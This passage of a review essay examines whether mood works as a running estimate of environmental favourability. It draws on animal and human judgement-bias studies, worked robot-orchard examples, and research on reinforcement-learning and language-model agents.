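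Neville, King and colleagues (2020), in *Reward and punisher experience alter rodent decision-making in a judgement bias task*, found the opposite. Before each test, they varied how many pleasant or unpleasant experiences rats had. Some of these were the sugar pellets and puffs of air also used in the test, and others were recordings of the calls that rats make in good or bad situations. In the test, a rat could wait and get either a pellet or a puff of air, or withdraw and get neither. Rats that had just received pellets withdrew more than rats that had just received puffs of air. The recorded calls made no difference, and *Balancing consistency and flexibility* also reports that such calls did not shift rats' optimism.

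The rats may have valued sugar less after the pleasant experiences. In a separate test, where each pellet required more lever presses than the last, they pressed an average of 159 times after many pleasant experiences and 174 times after many unpleasant ones. Fullness probably doesn't fully explain this difference, because it did not clearly depend on whether the experiences involved food. Neville and colleagues also estimated a general bias towards withdrawing after pellets, which could reflect lower expectations. However, the model that best balanced fit to the rats' choices with simplicity did not include this bias.

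The reversal also appeared in people. Neville, Dayan and colleagues (2021), in *Dissecting the links between reward and loss, decision-making, and self-reported affect*, gave 39 students a human version of the rats' task. In each of 180 trials, a student held down a key while 100 dots moved on a screen. Holding the key for the full two seconds won money if the dots were drifting one way and lost money if they were drifting the other way. Releasing the key early won and lost nothing. On two-thirds of trials, only one or two dots moved consistently in the true direction, so the students were mostly guessing.

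The screen showed the possible win and loss before each trial. For 20 students, the win rose and fell between 87p and £19.16 while the loss stayed at £10. For the other 19, the loss varied and the win stayed at £10. The students actually received a small fraction of these sums. Every ten trials, they rated how pleasant and how energetic they felt.

Neville and colleagues calculated each student's average earning rate with the same kind of running estimate that the starling could use for grubs, so the rate was a simple estimate of favourability. The students were fairly willing to take risks overall, but they became more cautious as this rate rose. The researchers had expected them to take more risks when the task was going well. The students were also more cautious after a better outcome on the previous trial, but raising the average by a pound had about eight times the effect of raising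 the last outcome by a pound.

Students gave higher mood ratings when recent outcomes had been better than expected and when the sums on offer were more favourable. Their average earning rate had no detectable effect on these ratings, and recent prediction errors had no detectable effect on their choices. Students who felt better overall tended to take fewer risks, although this result just missed statistical significance. The ratings fit the momentum view better than the view that mood is an estimate of how favourable the environment is. But, as in the gambling games, the ratings may have measured brief emotions more than mood, since feeling better did not make the students take more risks.

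### Why a rich world can make a gamble unnecessary

Good conditions can discourage risk-taking because an animal has more to lose. Suppose a starling sees a tussock that is equally likely to hide 12 grubs or a hawk. If there is a hawk, the bird will escape but spend an hour hiding instead of feeding. In rich fields, where it usually catches 20 grubs an hour, searching the tussock brings an average of 0.5 × 12 − 0.5 × 20 = −4 grubs. In poor fields, where it catches 5 an hour, the average is 0.5 × 12 − 0.5 × 5 = 3.5 grubs. The starling should therefore search the tussock only in poor fields, even if its beliefs about the tussock are the same in both.

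If grubs are also more likely in rich fields, the two effects oppose each other. With a 70% chance of grubs, the tussock in the rich fields is worth 0.7 × 12 − 0.3 × 20 = 2.4, so the bird should search it after all. A high average reward rate can therefore make an animal bolder or more cautious, depending on how much information it gives about the particular prospect. In the students' task, the dots were equally likely to drift either way however well a student had been doing, so a rich period gave students no good reason to be more optimistic.

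Neville and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that individuals in poor conditions have little to lose. This does not fit the students perfectly, because a loss did not keep them out of later trials, and the dots stayed on the screen for two seconds even if they released the key. Students with a high earning rate therefore gave up no more future earnings by losing or by holding the key longer. They may have been following a habit that works better outside the laboratory.

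The pay scheme gave them another reason, because the three students who earned the most would have their bonus doubled. Students who had been earning little would need to gamble to catch up, while those who had been earning a lot could protect their lead. This is close to the reserves view, with a place in the top three as the threshold. The effect of the last outcome might also come from the common mistaken belief that a win makes a loss more likely next time.

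The reversal may apply only to short periods. Davidson, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Negative Affect and Dispositional Pessimism on Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, asked 516 people about symptoms of anxiety and depression over the previous two weeks. The participants judged whether striped patches tilted left or right. A correct answer was worth a notional £4 for one direction and £1 for the other. When a patch was so close to vertical that people could only guess, they chose the £4 answer 60% of the time.

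People with more symptoms chose the £4 answer slightly less often, by about 0.3 percentage points for each extra point on the anxiety scale, which runs from 0 to 21. The best way to maximise earnings was to choose the £4 answer every time, because a pure guess at that direction was worth £2 on average, compared with 50p for the other. But the researchers also asked people to be accurate, which gave them a reason to choose both answers equally often.

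Davidson and colleagues then used the drift diffusion model to find out where the bias came from. In anxious people, evidence drifted less strongly towards the £4 answer while they were deciding. Their running total of evidence did not start closer to the £1 answer, as it should have if they had expected the worse outcome before seeing the patch. This doesn't fit the simplest version of the idea that mood is a prior, though people might rely on a prior more as they realise that a patch is hard to read. Davidson and colleagues had not planned this analysis. A questionnaire about general pessimism did not predict people's choices, so a "pessimistic" response in this test may have little to do with ordinary pessimism.

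### Separating the surroundings from reserves

Most of these experiments can't show which view of mood is right. A rat moved from a comfortable cage to a damp, unpredictable one is in worse surroundings, may be weaker, and has experienced a change for the worse. Its pessimism would make sense if mood tracked any of these. The result is harder to explain if mood follows only a body clock. It also gives little support to the idea that low mood mainly serves to make animals give up goals, since the rat has not failed at anything. The students' task separated the level of reward from surprises, but only over a few minutes.

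A better experiment would use the judgement bias test on fat and thin starlings in both rich and poor surroundings. Researchers could keep the birds for several weeks in enclosures where searches for food usually succeed or usually fail, and top up their food at night to control their weight. They would then train the birds to go to one perch after a dark signal for a long bath, and to another after a pale signal for a short bath. The test signals would be shades in between. Baths are a better reward than food because thin birds would want food more. Researchers could measure how hard each group works for a bath to check whether the groups value baths differently.

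If mood estimates how well effort is rewarded in the surroundings, the birds whose searches succeeded should choose the long-bath perch more often, whatever their weight. If mood reflects energy reserves, the fat birds should differ from the thin ones in both enclosures. The direction of that difference would depend on how close the thin birds were to starving, so the researchers would need to test birds at several weights. If only the combination matters, as the energy budget rule implies, the effect of weight should differ between enclosures. The researchers could also test the birds again after weeks of steady conditions. Any difference between the enclosures should last if mood tracks the surroundings, and fade if it tracks momentum.

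Such an experiment would need many birds. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two separate groups, the number of birds needed in each group is roughly 16 divided by the square of the effect size. An effect of 0.4 would require about 100 birds per group, and the average effect of 0.2 that Lagisz and colleagues found would require about 400. Testing each bird under every condition would reduce the number, but researchers would have to wait between conditions for the previous mood to wear off, and nobody knows how long that takes in starlings.

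## Whether an artificial agent would need such an estimate

An engineer building an artificial agent, a program that chooses actions and receives rewards for them, could leave out hunger and the body clock. Whether or not the agent feels anything, it would still need something like mood if it faces problems where the best action depends on a slowly changing summary of how well effort has been rewarded.

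### When one number is enough

Suppose a robot picks fruit in an orchard. Its attempts to find ripe fruit succeed 80% of the time in a good season and 20% of the time in a bad one, whichever plant it tries. The robot can't see which kind of season it is, and starts by treating the two as equally likely.

A success is four times as likely in a good season as in a bad one, so it multiplies the odds of a good season by 4. A failure multiplies them by 1/4. Since a success and a failure cancel out in either order, the odds are always

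4^(successes − failures) to 1

After two failures the odds are 1 to 16, which is a 1 in 17 chance of a good season. A robot with 10 successes and 12 failures has the same odds. It only needs to store the number of successes minus failures, not which plants it tried or when.

Suppose a piece of fruit is worth 1 unit of battery and each attempt uses 0.3. After one failure, the next attempt has a 32% chance of success, so it is barely worthwhile. After two failures the chance is 23.5%, and a robot that considered only the next attempt should stop. A robot with many attempts left should persist longer, because it might discover that the season is good. But its best stopping point still depends only on the count and the number of attempts left. The count also applies to kinds of plant the robot has never tried, which makes it resemble a mood.

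An estimate of favourability is useful only if the best action differs between good and bad conditions. The robot therefore benefits from knowing the season only if it can stop picking. If it had to continue, every plant would be an equally good choice in either season.

### A count that leaks

If the season can change, past outcomes become less informative with time, so the robot's estimate should drift back towards 50% between attempts, as the resting starling's did. After two failures, the robot puts the chance of a good season at 5.9%. Before its next attempt, that rises to 6.8% if the chance of a switch between attempts is 1%, and to 14.7% if it is 10%.

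The leak also limits how confident the robot can become. If the season never changed, a robot with 20 successes would need 20 failures to return to even odds. If the season switches once in 100 attempts on average, three failures in a row are enough to bring it just below even odds, no matter how long the good run was.

A leaking count is still a single number, and it behaves much like the running estimates in theories of mood. It changes slowly if each result is only weak evidence about the season. If attempts succeeded 55% of the time in good seasons and 45% in bad ones, each result would change the odds by a factor of only about 1.2. The robot would then need 14 more failures than successes to become as pessimistic as two failures made it before.

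### When one number loses information

An agent in an unknown environment has to act on its beliefs about that environment. Researchers formalise this as a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, in which the agent's beliefs are part of its situation. The agent can plan ahead without knowing how the environment works, because it knows how each possible result would change its beliefs. In the orchard, a single count represents those beliefs.

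*A resource rational account of the explore-exploit dilemma via metareasoning* (Godara and Alemán, 2024) applies this framework to an agent that chooses repeatedly between N options, each with its own unknown chance of success. Because the options are unrelated, the agent needs 2N numbers rather than one, a count of successes and a count of failures for each option. If the agent starts by treating every possible chance of success as equally likely, its estimate for an option is (successes + 1) / (attempts + 2).

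Suppose one robot has found fruit on 9 of 10 apple trees and 1 of 10 pear trees, while another has found it on 5 of 10 trees of each kind. Both have succeeded half the time overall. But the first should go to the apple trees, where it has an 83% chance of success, while the second can expect only 50% from either kind. A single number for how well things are going would not show this difference.

A single number may also not be enough when all the options share the same chance of success. If that chance could be anything from 0 to 100%, a robot with one success in two attempts and a robot with 50 in 100 should both estimate it at 50%. After one more failure, the first should lower its estimate to 40%, but the second only to 49.5%. Each robot therefore needs to track both its estimate and the amount of evidence behind it. An agent that doesn't know how quickly conditions change has a similar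 problem, as with the starlings that had almost the same estimate after four failures but should have waited for different lengths of time.

Conditions can also vary in several independent ways. Suppose the orchard may be muddy as well as short of fruit, and the mud is unrelated to the harvest. A robot that expects plenty of fruit and deep mud should pick from the trees beside the path, while one that expects little fruit and firm ground should save its battery. On a single scale from bad to good, both situations might fall in the middle. Each independent factor that affects the best action therefore adds at least one number to the estimate, which is why Nettle and Bateson use separate axes for reward and threat. *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)* (2025) accordingly proposes giving agents several signals, including curiosity, stress and confidence.

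This is consistent with the model in which Trimmer and colleagues reduced five features of an encounter to two numbers, because those two numbers are enough only for making the decision. If the animal learns that predators are faster than it thought, it can't calculate its new thresholds from the old ones without knowing the other four features. Something has to keep track of them, even if the part of the brain that makes the decision receives only two numbers. Trimmer and colleagues also expect social situations, where a choice affects later encounters, to require at least one more dimension, which might help to distinguish states such as fear and anger.

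In some environments, an agent doesn't need a running estimate. If a camera shows a fruit-picking robot how much ripe fruit there is, the robot learns nothing more from its earlier failures. If the picture is blurred, it should combine what it sees with what it learned from those failures. Nettle and Bateson's point about autocorrelation applies to robots too, so a running estimate is also unnecessary in a familiar orchard that never changes, or in one where each attempt is unrelated to the last.

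### Agents that share a hidden factor across options

Researchers have been adding emotions to artificial agents since the 1990s. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) surveys 52 papers on agents that learn from rewards. Some of these papers reported that agents with emotions adapted better to change than agents without them. This is weak evidence that the agents needed emotions, because an emotion that depends on past events also gives an agent extra memory. A fairer comparison would give the agent without emotions the same amount of memory and let it learn how to use that memory.

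Streicher and Dayan's *Mood-Inspired Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation in Non-stationary Environments with Temporal Autocorrelation* is the closest project to the orchard example. The agent chooses between several options whose rewards it has to learn. A hidden factor affects the quality of every option and changes gradually, so current conditions help predict later ones.

A shared factor changes what the agent should infer from a disappointing reward. Suppose option A used to give a reward of 10 and option B a reward of 8, but A has just given 4. If only A has got worse, the agent should switch to B, but if the hidden factor has lowered every reward by 6, B would now give 2 and the agent should stay with A. Trying B once would help the agent tell these cases apart, and would also help it estimate the rewards of options it hasn't tried recently.

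Streicher and Dayan calculate the best behaviour for an agent that knows how the hidden factor changes, as a standard for judging other agents. They then describe an agent that has to discover this for itself, using meta-gradient reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts how an agent learns as well as what it does. They had already used the method to improve exploration in a task where rewards did not change.

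In Eldar and colleagues' theory, mood alters how rewards feel. Streicher and Dayan suggest that their agent could learn its own version of this by finding the "subjective" reward that leads to the best learning. They plan to compare the result with existing models of mood. If the agent learned to inflate rewards after a run of pleasant surprises, without being designed to, that would be good evidence that the momentum theory describes a useful way to learn. So far they have a well-chosen problem and a standard of comparison, but they have not measured a benefit from mood.

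### Momentum in an agent's policy

Chelu and Precup (2025), in *Mood as an Extrapolation Engine for Adaptive Learning & Decision-Making*, report a clearer benefit. They work with actor-critic agents, in which one part (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates how much reward each action will lead to. At each round of learning, the actor shifts towards the actions with the highest estimates, with a penalty for changing too much at once. Chelu and Precup add a mood-like momentum term, so that the actor responds to

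current estimate + w × (current estimate − previous estimate)

If the estimate for an action has risen from 5 to 7 and w is 0.5, the actor treats it as 8, so the agent acts as though the improvement will continue.

The mathematics is in an earlier paper, *Functional Acceleration for Policy Mirror Descent* (Chelu and Precup, 2024), which proves that an idealised agent can learn in fewer rounds by looking one round ahead. Apart from small error terms, the guaranteed limit on the agent's shortfall from the best policy is multiplied by γ² each round instead of γ, where γ is the weight on reward one step later. If γ is 0.9, ten rounds reduce this limit to 12% of its original size with looking ahead, and to 35% without. But looking ahead requires two evaluations per round, so fewer rounds don't necessarily mean less computation. The momentum version avoids the second evaluation by assuming that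 recent changes will continue, but the proof does not cover this version directly.

Chelu and Precup compared the momentum version with the same method without momentum on sets of 50 randomly generated decision problems, measuring each agent's total shortfall over the first 10 or 20 rounds. Momentum helped more when each action could lead to only a few next states, when distant rewards mattered more, and when there were more actions to choose from. In smaller problems with an inaccurate critic, momentum still helped if the critic's errors were moderate. When the errors were large, the agent overshot and its behaviour oscillated, much as mood oscillates in Eldar and Niv's feedback loop.

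These results support momentum as a way to learn faster, but not the idea that an agent needs to estimate how favourable its environment is. Each problem stayed the same throughout, so there were no good or bad spells to track. Each action in each situation also had its own momentum term, whereas mood in Eldar and colleagues' model is one average that carries over from tree to tree. An agent with this kind of momentum could fail at one task and learn nothing about its prospects in another.

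### Letting mood evolve

Another way to test whether mood is useful is to let its effects evolve. In *Normative Feeling*, Anagnou, Polani and Salge (2025) simulated populations that began with 100 agents sharing a food supply. The supply rose and fell between 0 and 20 units per step and averaged 10. Agents died if they ran out of energy and reproduced if they had plenty, and their offspring inherited their traits with occasional random changes.

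Each agent had a mood, represented by a single number:

new mood = (old mood + α × weighted sum of signals) × β

The signals included hunger, recent gains or losses of energy, and the sight of others being punished. The number α set how strongly the signals affected mood, and β set how quickly mood faded. Mood then changed how much the agent tried to eat. The weights started at random values, so nobody had decided in advance what should improve mood or what a good mood should do.

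Each version of the simulation ran 1,000 times, for 2,000 steps each time. When agents only competed for food, they evolved to eat more when they were hungry or losing energy. They ate so much that populations collapsed when the supply fell. In the other version, agents could punish those who ate more than they tolerated. A punished agent lost 0.6 units of energy, and the punisher lost 0.06. These agents evolved to eat less when they were losing energy, because a loss of energy often meant that others were punishing them.

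To check that mood caused the change in eating, Anagnou and colleagues artificially improved every agent's mood for 200 steps at a time. On average, agents in the version with punishment then ate more. Some of these populations also avoided the cycle of growth and collapse, although punishment used so much energy that they stayed small.

The same loss of energy therefore led to more effort in one environment and less in the other. This fits the disagreement over whether hungry animals should be bold or cautious, and it suggests that an engineer couldn't give every agent the same rule for responding to a bad mood.

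The simulation is less informative about whether the agents needed mood, because neither version had a comparison group without it. Evolution could have made mood irrelevant by reducing its weights to zero, but in the populations with punishment, some of the important weights tended to end up away from zero. Anagnou and colleagues take this as a sign that the link between mood and eating was useful. That is plausible, but an agent with a direct link from energy loss to eating might have done just as well.

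### Need or convenience

Even in the orchard, where one number is enough, the robot doesn't have to store that number. It could keep a complete record of its attempts and recount the successes and failures before each decision. Its behaviour would depend on how favourable the season seemed, as if it had a mood, but it would hold no lasting estimate. The problem determines what the robot's behaviour should depend on, but whether a separate number is worth storing depends on the limits on its memory and computation.

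A single estimate of how favourable the environment is can greatly reduce what an agent has to track. An agent that chooses between ten unrelated options up to 100 times could have about 3 × 10²² different combinations of success and failure counts for each option. If all ten options depend on one good or bad season that never changes, the agent needs only the number of attempts so far and its successes minus failures, which together have 5,151 possible combinations. An agent with little memory or experience could learn what to do much more easily in the second case. But a large neural network may compress its history in other ways, so it wouldn't necessarily end up with one number that resembled mood.

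A single number could also save time when several parts of an agent need the same information. Fumarola and Ruan (2025), in *Knobs of the Mind*, compared an agent called Mood-A2C with three others designed to learn safely or to adjust their own learning:

| Agent | Reward | Collisions | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood-A2C | 0.87 | 0.025 | 770 |
| Meta-Grad A2C | 0.85 | 0.018 | 84 |
| CPO | 0.81 | 0.011 | 180 |
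| SAC-Safety | 0.74 | 0.045 | 320 |

Mood-A2C's main advantage was speed. It ran about nine times as fast as Meta-Grad A2C and earned slightly more reward, but it had more collisions than two of the other methods. Its "mood" is a control that people can adjust while the agent is running, so the result doesn't show that an agent benefits from estimating favourability for itself.

Godara investigates more directly what kind of emotional control would benefit an agent. *A functional model for emotions*, a project description published by the DFG, Germany's main research funder, treats emotions as a higher-level controller that adjusts how an agent learns, plans and chooses. The plan is to optimise this controller for survival across many environments without deciding beforehand what form the emotions should take. If a single slow estimate of favourability emerged in some environments and not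 others, that would show when it was useful.

The published work is narrower. Despite its title, Godara's (2024) abstract, *Meta-learning emotional control in bandit tasks*, is about metareasoning, or deciding how much to think before acting. In Godara and Alemán's full version, an agent chooses between two options with unknown chances of reward, and can accept a penalty to plan further ahead before each choice. As the penalty increased, the agent explored less and repeated its choices more, as people do when they are short of time or have a lot on their minds.

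The best amount of planning also depended on how rewarding the environment was. Agents planned most where rewards were scarce if planning took few resources, and where rewards were plentiful if it took many. Mood could therefore help an agent decide how hard to think as well as how hard to try. But Godara and Alemán's agent has no mood variable, because it can work out how rewarding each option is from its four counts.

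Engineers could test whether such an estimate is only a convenience by training agents with different amounts of memory in an environment like the orchard, where conditions are hidden and change slowly. Half the agents would also have a running estimate of their recent success. If the estimate mainly saves memory, it should help the agents with the least memory most, and it should not help agents that can remember enough of their past to work it out themselves.

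## Whether trained agents form such an estimate

Training could also shape an agent's memory to hold an estimate of favourability without an engineer adding one. The best place to look for this is meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains on many environments and so learns to adapt to a new one from its experience there.

### Learning with fixed weights

Suppose a robot trains in thousands of orchards, some in good seasons and some in bad ones. At each step, its neural network receives what the robot sees, what it last did and what reward followed. The network is recurrent, so its activity at one step feeds into the next, and this changing activity is the robot's internal state. A standard learning algorithm slowly adjusts the network's weights, the strengths of the connections between its units, to increase the reward the robot collects over a whole visit.

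After training, the researchers freeze the weights and send the robot to a new orchard. It can still give up after a few failures, because each failure changes its network's activity, which determines what it does next. The slow training has produced a faster way of learning inside the network. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) describe the weights as encoding the fast algorithm and the activity as storing its current state.

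Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, showed that such an agent can adjust its own learning rate. Their agent chose repeatedly between two options whose chances of reward changed slowly in some episodes and quickly in others. It had to work out which kind of episode it was in from its rewards alone. It did better than a simple learner with the best fixed learning rate, which was 0.5. When the researchers fitted a simple learning rule to the agent's choices, the estimated learning rate was higher in the fast-changing episodes, although the agent's weights were the same in both. In simpler versions of the task, an agent that received no information about its rewards did no better than chance.

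### What the internal state comes to hold

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why training should make an agent's memory track the evidence that matters. Suppose the robot trains in 10,000 orchards in good seasons, where 80% of attempts succeed, and 10,000 in bad seasons, where 20% do. The first two attempts will both fail in about 400 of the good orchards and 6,400 of the bad ones. The third attempt will succeed in about 320 of those good orchards and 1,280 of those bad ones, or 1,600 out of 6,800.

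A network that has to predict the third result therefore does best by answering 23.5% after two failures, the same answer that Bayesian updating gives. It doesn't need to be told that there are seasons. But to give the best answer after every possible history, it has to keep track in its memory of the number of successes minus failures, because the answer depends on that difference.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested whether real networks do this. In each of 14 short tasks, they compared trained networks with a Bayes-optimal agent, which makes the best possible use of its evidence given how common each environment is. Ten tasks involved predicting the next observation, and four involved choosing between two options. The networks behaved almost identically to the Bayes-optimal agent.

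Mikulik and colleagues compared the internal states of the trained and optimal agents by training further networks to translate each agent's states into the other's, then testing whether the translated states led to the same behaviour. The trained agents' states translated well into the optimal agent's, but the reverse translation was less reliable. The trained agents seemed to store more information than they needed. For example, an optimal predictor of coin tosses is in the same state after heads, tails, heads as after tails, heads, heads, because only the totals matter, but a trained agent may be in a different state after each sequence.

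In the tasks with two options, the states of untrained networks could often be translated about as well as those of trained ones. A large random network tends to have a different pattern of activity after every history, so a powerful enough decoder can recover the totals even though the network doesn't use them. Decoding an estimate from an agent's activity is therefore weak evidence that the estimate guides the agent's behaviour.

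*Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2018) provides stronger evidence of this kind. The researchers trained a network on a version of Behrens and colleagues' task with stable and volatile periods, and about 37% of the network's units tracked volatility. When they reduced the activity of the two units that tracked it most closely, the network learned more slowly. Those units seem to have helped set the learning rate, as an estimate of volatility should.

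However, this was an estimate of how fast conditions were changing, not of how good they were. The two options' chances of reward always added up to 100%, so the environment was never rich or poor overall, and estimating how favourable it was would not have helped the network. The 2016 experiment on changing rewards had the same feature.

In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) let the two options change independently and compared ordinary meta-trained agents with agents whose memory also learned to predict the next observation and reward. Both kinds earned close to the maximum, but the predicting agents' internal states were closer to Bayes-optimal beliefs. An agent can therefore behave almost perfectly without forming a compact estimate.

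Compact beliefs did help in harder tasks. In one, the agent chose between two doors, one hiding a reward of 10 points and the other a tiger that carried a penalty of 100. It could also give up 1 point to listen for an unreliable clue. When the tiger moved around and the clues were poor, only the predicting agents came close to the best possible result. Kuo and colleagues also trained agents with clues that were right 70% of the time and tested them with clues that were right 80%. The predicting agents lost an average of 15.9 points and the ordinary ones 25.6. But these beliefs were about where the tiger was, so they still weren't estimates of whether effort was generally worthwhile.

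Agents can also hold information for much longer than one step. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) reports that researchers could read an agent's position as far as 50 to 100 steps into the past and future from its recurrent activity. A mood would need this kind of persistence, but for information about reward instead of position.

### Recognising a task or estimating favourability

An agent that behaves differently in good and bad orchards may only have learned to tell them apart. It could have one internal state for orchards in a bad season and an unrelated one for empty fish ponds, even if both lead it to stop trying. A favourability estimate would be a single quantity that falls after failures in either place.

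Researchers could look for four signs of such an estimate. They should be able to read from the agent's internal state how well its effort has been rewarded, ideally with a decoder fitted in orchards and then tested at ponds. The estimate should change slowly enough to outlast any single result. It should carry over between unrelated sources of reward, so that failing to find apples makes the agent less willing to fish. And if the researchers change the estimate directly, the agent should put in more or less effort, or become more or less cautious, while everything it sees stays the same.

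The 2018 experiment comes closest to showing that trained agents form such an estimate, but it studied how volatile the environment was, not how favourable. The researchers read the network's estimate of volatility and changed it directly, which altered how fast the network learned. Mikulik and colleagues and Kuo and colleagues tested only whether internal states matched the correct beliefs. None of these experiments tested whether success at one task affected effort at an unrelated one, and the networks usually had no option to rest.

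In the 2016 experiments, the researchers reset the agent's internal state at the start of each episode, so nothing could carry over from one episode to the next. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) describes another common arrangement, in which the agent meets the same hidden conditions over several episodes and keeps its memory between them. A test for mood would also need to keep the memory when the task changes.

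The agent should also have acquired the estimate through training. Anagnou and colleagues gave each agent a number as its mood, so their simulation can show how a mood is useful but not whether training would produce one.

### A judgement bias test for an artificial agent

Researchers could adapt the test they use on rats and bees to look for carry-over. Suppose a robot begins each day by picking fruit, and then sees a light. If the light is bright, the left lever gives 4 units of reward. If it is dim, the right lever gives 1. The wrong lever gives nothing. The robot's camera is unreliable, so the light sometimes appears to be of intermediate brightness, and the robot has to learn whether that usually means bright or dim.

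The researchers train two groups of networks. In the linked group's world, good seasons bring more fruit, and 70% of lights are bright in good seasons compared with 30% in bad ones. In the unlinked group's world, half the lights are bright in every season. The researchers then freeze the weights and make each robot's first three attempts at picking fruit either all succeed or all fail. They then show it an intermediate light that is three times as likely to appear when the true light is dim as when it is bright.

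The left lever is the better choice whenever the chance of a bright light is above 20%. With the same success rates as in the earlier orchards, and both seasons equally common, a Bayes-optimal agent should respond as follows:

| Group | First three attempts | Chance that the light is bright | Best lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked | All succeed | 43% | Left |
| Linked | All fail | 13% | Right |
| Unlinked | Either | 25% | Left |

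In the linked group, an agent with no affect would look optimistic after successes and pessimistic after failures, because it would have used the fruit as evidence about the light. This is the most important confound, and it applies to animals too, since nobody knows which rewards went together in the environments where they evolved.

A bias in the unlinked group would be more interesting, because it would mean that the effects of success and failure had spread further than the evidence justified. People show a similar bias when they judge muggings more likely after a sad film. But a bias in the networks could also mean that they had not finished learning, so the researchers should check whether it shrinks with further training.

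The experiment would also need to control for other explanations. In rats and students, good outcomes sometimes led to more caution, possibly because individuals in rich conditions have more to lose. To prevent this, both levers should take the same time, and neither should affect how long the robot has left to pick fruit. Picking fruit should also use a different movement from pressing the left lever, or success could strengthen the lever press without changing any expectation. Finally, the robots should have met similar runs of luck during training. Otherwise, thirty failures in a row might put a network into an unfamiliar state in which its behaviour means very little.

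Some agents may be cautious regardless of what has happened to them. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) notes that Bayes-optimal agents are risk-neutral because they consider only the average reward. It shows that a different training procedure can make agents sensitive to risk. To distinguish this kind of caution from low mood, researchers should compare the same network after good and bad histories.

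The test would be easier to run on robots than on starlings. Researchers could copy a robot's internal state after its successes or failures, show the copy a single intermediate light, and then discard it. The robot would never learn that the test lights were special, and researchers wouldn't have to wait for its mood to wear off. However, copies of one network count as only one subject, so researchers would have to train many networks from different starting weights. They should also insert progressively longer neutral tasks between the fruit and the light to find out how long the effect lasts.

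If there is a bias, the researchers could look for its cause by identifying the pattern of activity that distinguishes robots with good histories from robots with bad ones, then adding that pattern to a robot with an average history. If the pattern represents favourability, the robot should press the left lever more readily and also keep picking fruit for longer. A random pattern of the same strength should have much less effect.

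Existing tests of optimism in language models measure something other than mood. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) asks a model how likely a good or bad situation is, first for an abstract person and then for the model itself. This could reveal a constant bias in the model's favour but not a mood, because the test doesn't vary what has happened to the model beforehand.

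### Language models that rate their happiness

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models*, did vary what happened beforehand. They gave four OpenAI language models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, a text version of the gambling game used to develop the happiness equation. Each model completed 30 sessions of 90 choices and rated its happiness along the way. The researchers compared the results with those of 747 people.

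The models gave higher ratings after gains than after losses, as people did. The equation fitted the ratings well, with an average pseudo-R² of 0.65 across models and people, where 1 would be a perfect fit. All four models had a higher baseline than people, but none differed reliably from people in how strongly surprises affected their ratings. Past results affected the ratings of the two newest models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, for longer than they affected people's. The paper calls the parameter for how long this effect lasts "affective decay", although a higher value means slower decay.

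These results show that the models' ratings follow a human pattern, but not why. Language models learn from human writing, including descriptions of how people feel when they win and lose, so they could produce the same ratings by predicting what a person would say. The training of modern models also pushes them to act like a character with human-like traits, as Anthropic explains in its summary of its research on emotion concepts (2026). If that character is cheerful, this could account for the high baseline.

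A useful control would be to show the model a record of someone else's gambles and ask how happy that person would be. If the answers matched the model's ratings of its own happiness, there would be no need to suppose that it had a mood. The longer effect of past results can also be explained without a mood. A model's weights stay fixed during a session, so earlier gambles can affect its ratings only through the session's text, and newer models may just make better use of long texts.

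The game also wasn't designed to detect a favourability estimate. Gains, losses and mixed gambles came in random order, so there were no lasting good or bad spells to track. The researchers used separate equations for choices and ratings, so their analysis doesn't show whether a model took more risks after rating itself happier. GPT-3.5 weighted losses 2.72 times as heavily as gains, while GPT-4.1 weighted them only 0.57 times as heavily and gambled about as often as people. These are lasting differences between models and don't show that any one model's choices changed after good or bad luck. Wang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that later models may differ again.

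Researchers can examine a model's internal activity instead of relying on what it reports. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's models. But a model would need a concept of sadness to write about a sad character, so finding one doesn't show that the model keeps a running summary of its own successes. To test for that, researchers could give a model a series of tasks that it solves or fails, then check whether its earlier results still affect its internal activity during an unrelated task that never mentions feelings. They could compare it with a model that had only read about another model's failures.

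### Agents with disorder-like behaviour

In *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Prasad (2026) avoids the problem of imitation by using agents that were not trained on text. The agents learned to reach goals in simple simulated mazes, and Prasad changed one part of their training at a time to produce behaviour resembling seven disorders, including anxiety, depression and addiction.

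In the anxiety setting, an appraisal (an automatic evaluation of the agent's situation) measured "coping potential", which fell when more threats were in view. Agents lost reward when their coping potential was low. As Prasad increased this penalty, the share of agents choosing a valuable goal near danger over a safer, less valuable one fell from 73% to zero. When Prasad kept the size and frequency of the penalty the same but broke its connection to the threats in view, the agents mostly chose the goal near danger again, so the avoidance depended on the penalty tracking those threats. But Prasad designed the appraisal and decided how it affected reward, so this doesn't show that an agent would develop such a signal by itself.

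The depression setting is even further from an estimate of favourability, because it penalised the agent for every step forward. Forward moves fell from 81% of actions to 71% at a moderate penalty, and to zero at the two highest. The agents learned to avoid effort because it was now penalised, not because a run of failures had led them to conclude that it was pointless.

The changes were also in the agents' weights. Prasad's design has no recurrent memory that could carry a mood from one moment to the next, and even a healthy agent needed another 150,000 training steps before a new setting produced the matching behaviour. In a meta-trained agent, a bad spell could change behaviour within a few steps while the weights stayed fixed.

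After Prasad removed the settings and continued training, mania, compulsive checking and addiction disappeared, but the anxious agents chose the goal near danger only 20% of the time. Their anxiety lasted, though nobody had designed it to, because they kept to the safe route and never learned that the other one no longer carried a penalty. Trimmer and colleagues' resting individuals stayed inactive for much the same reason, although they would eventually have tried again.

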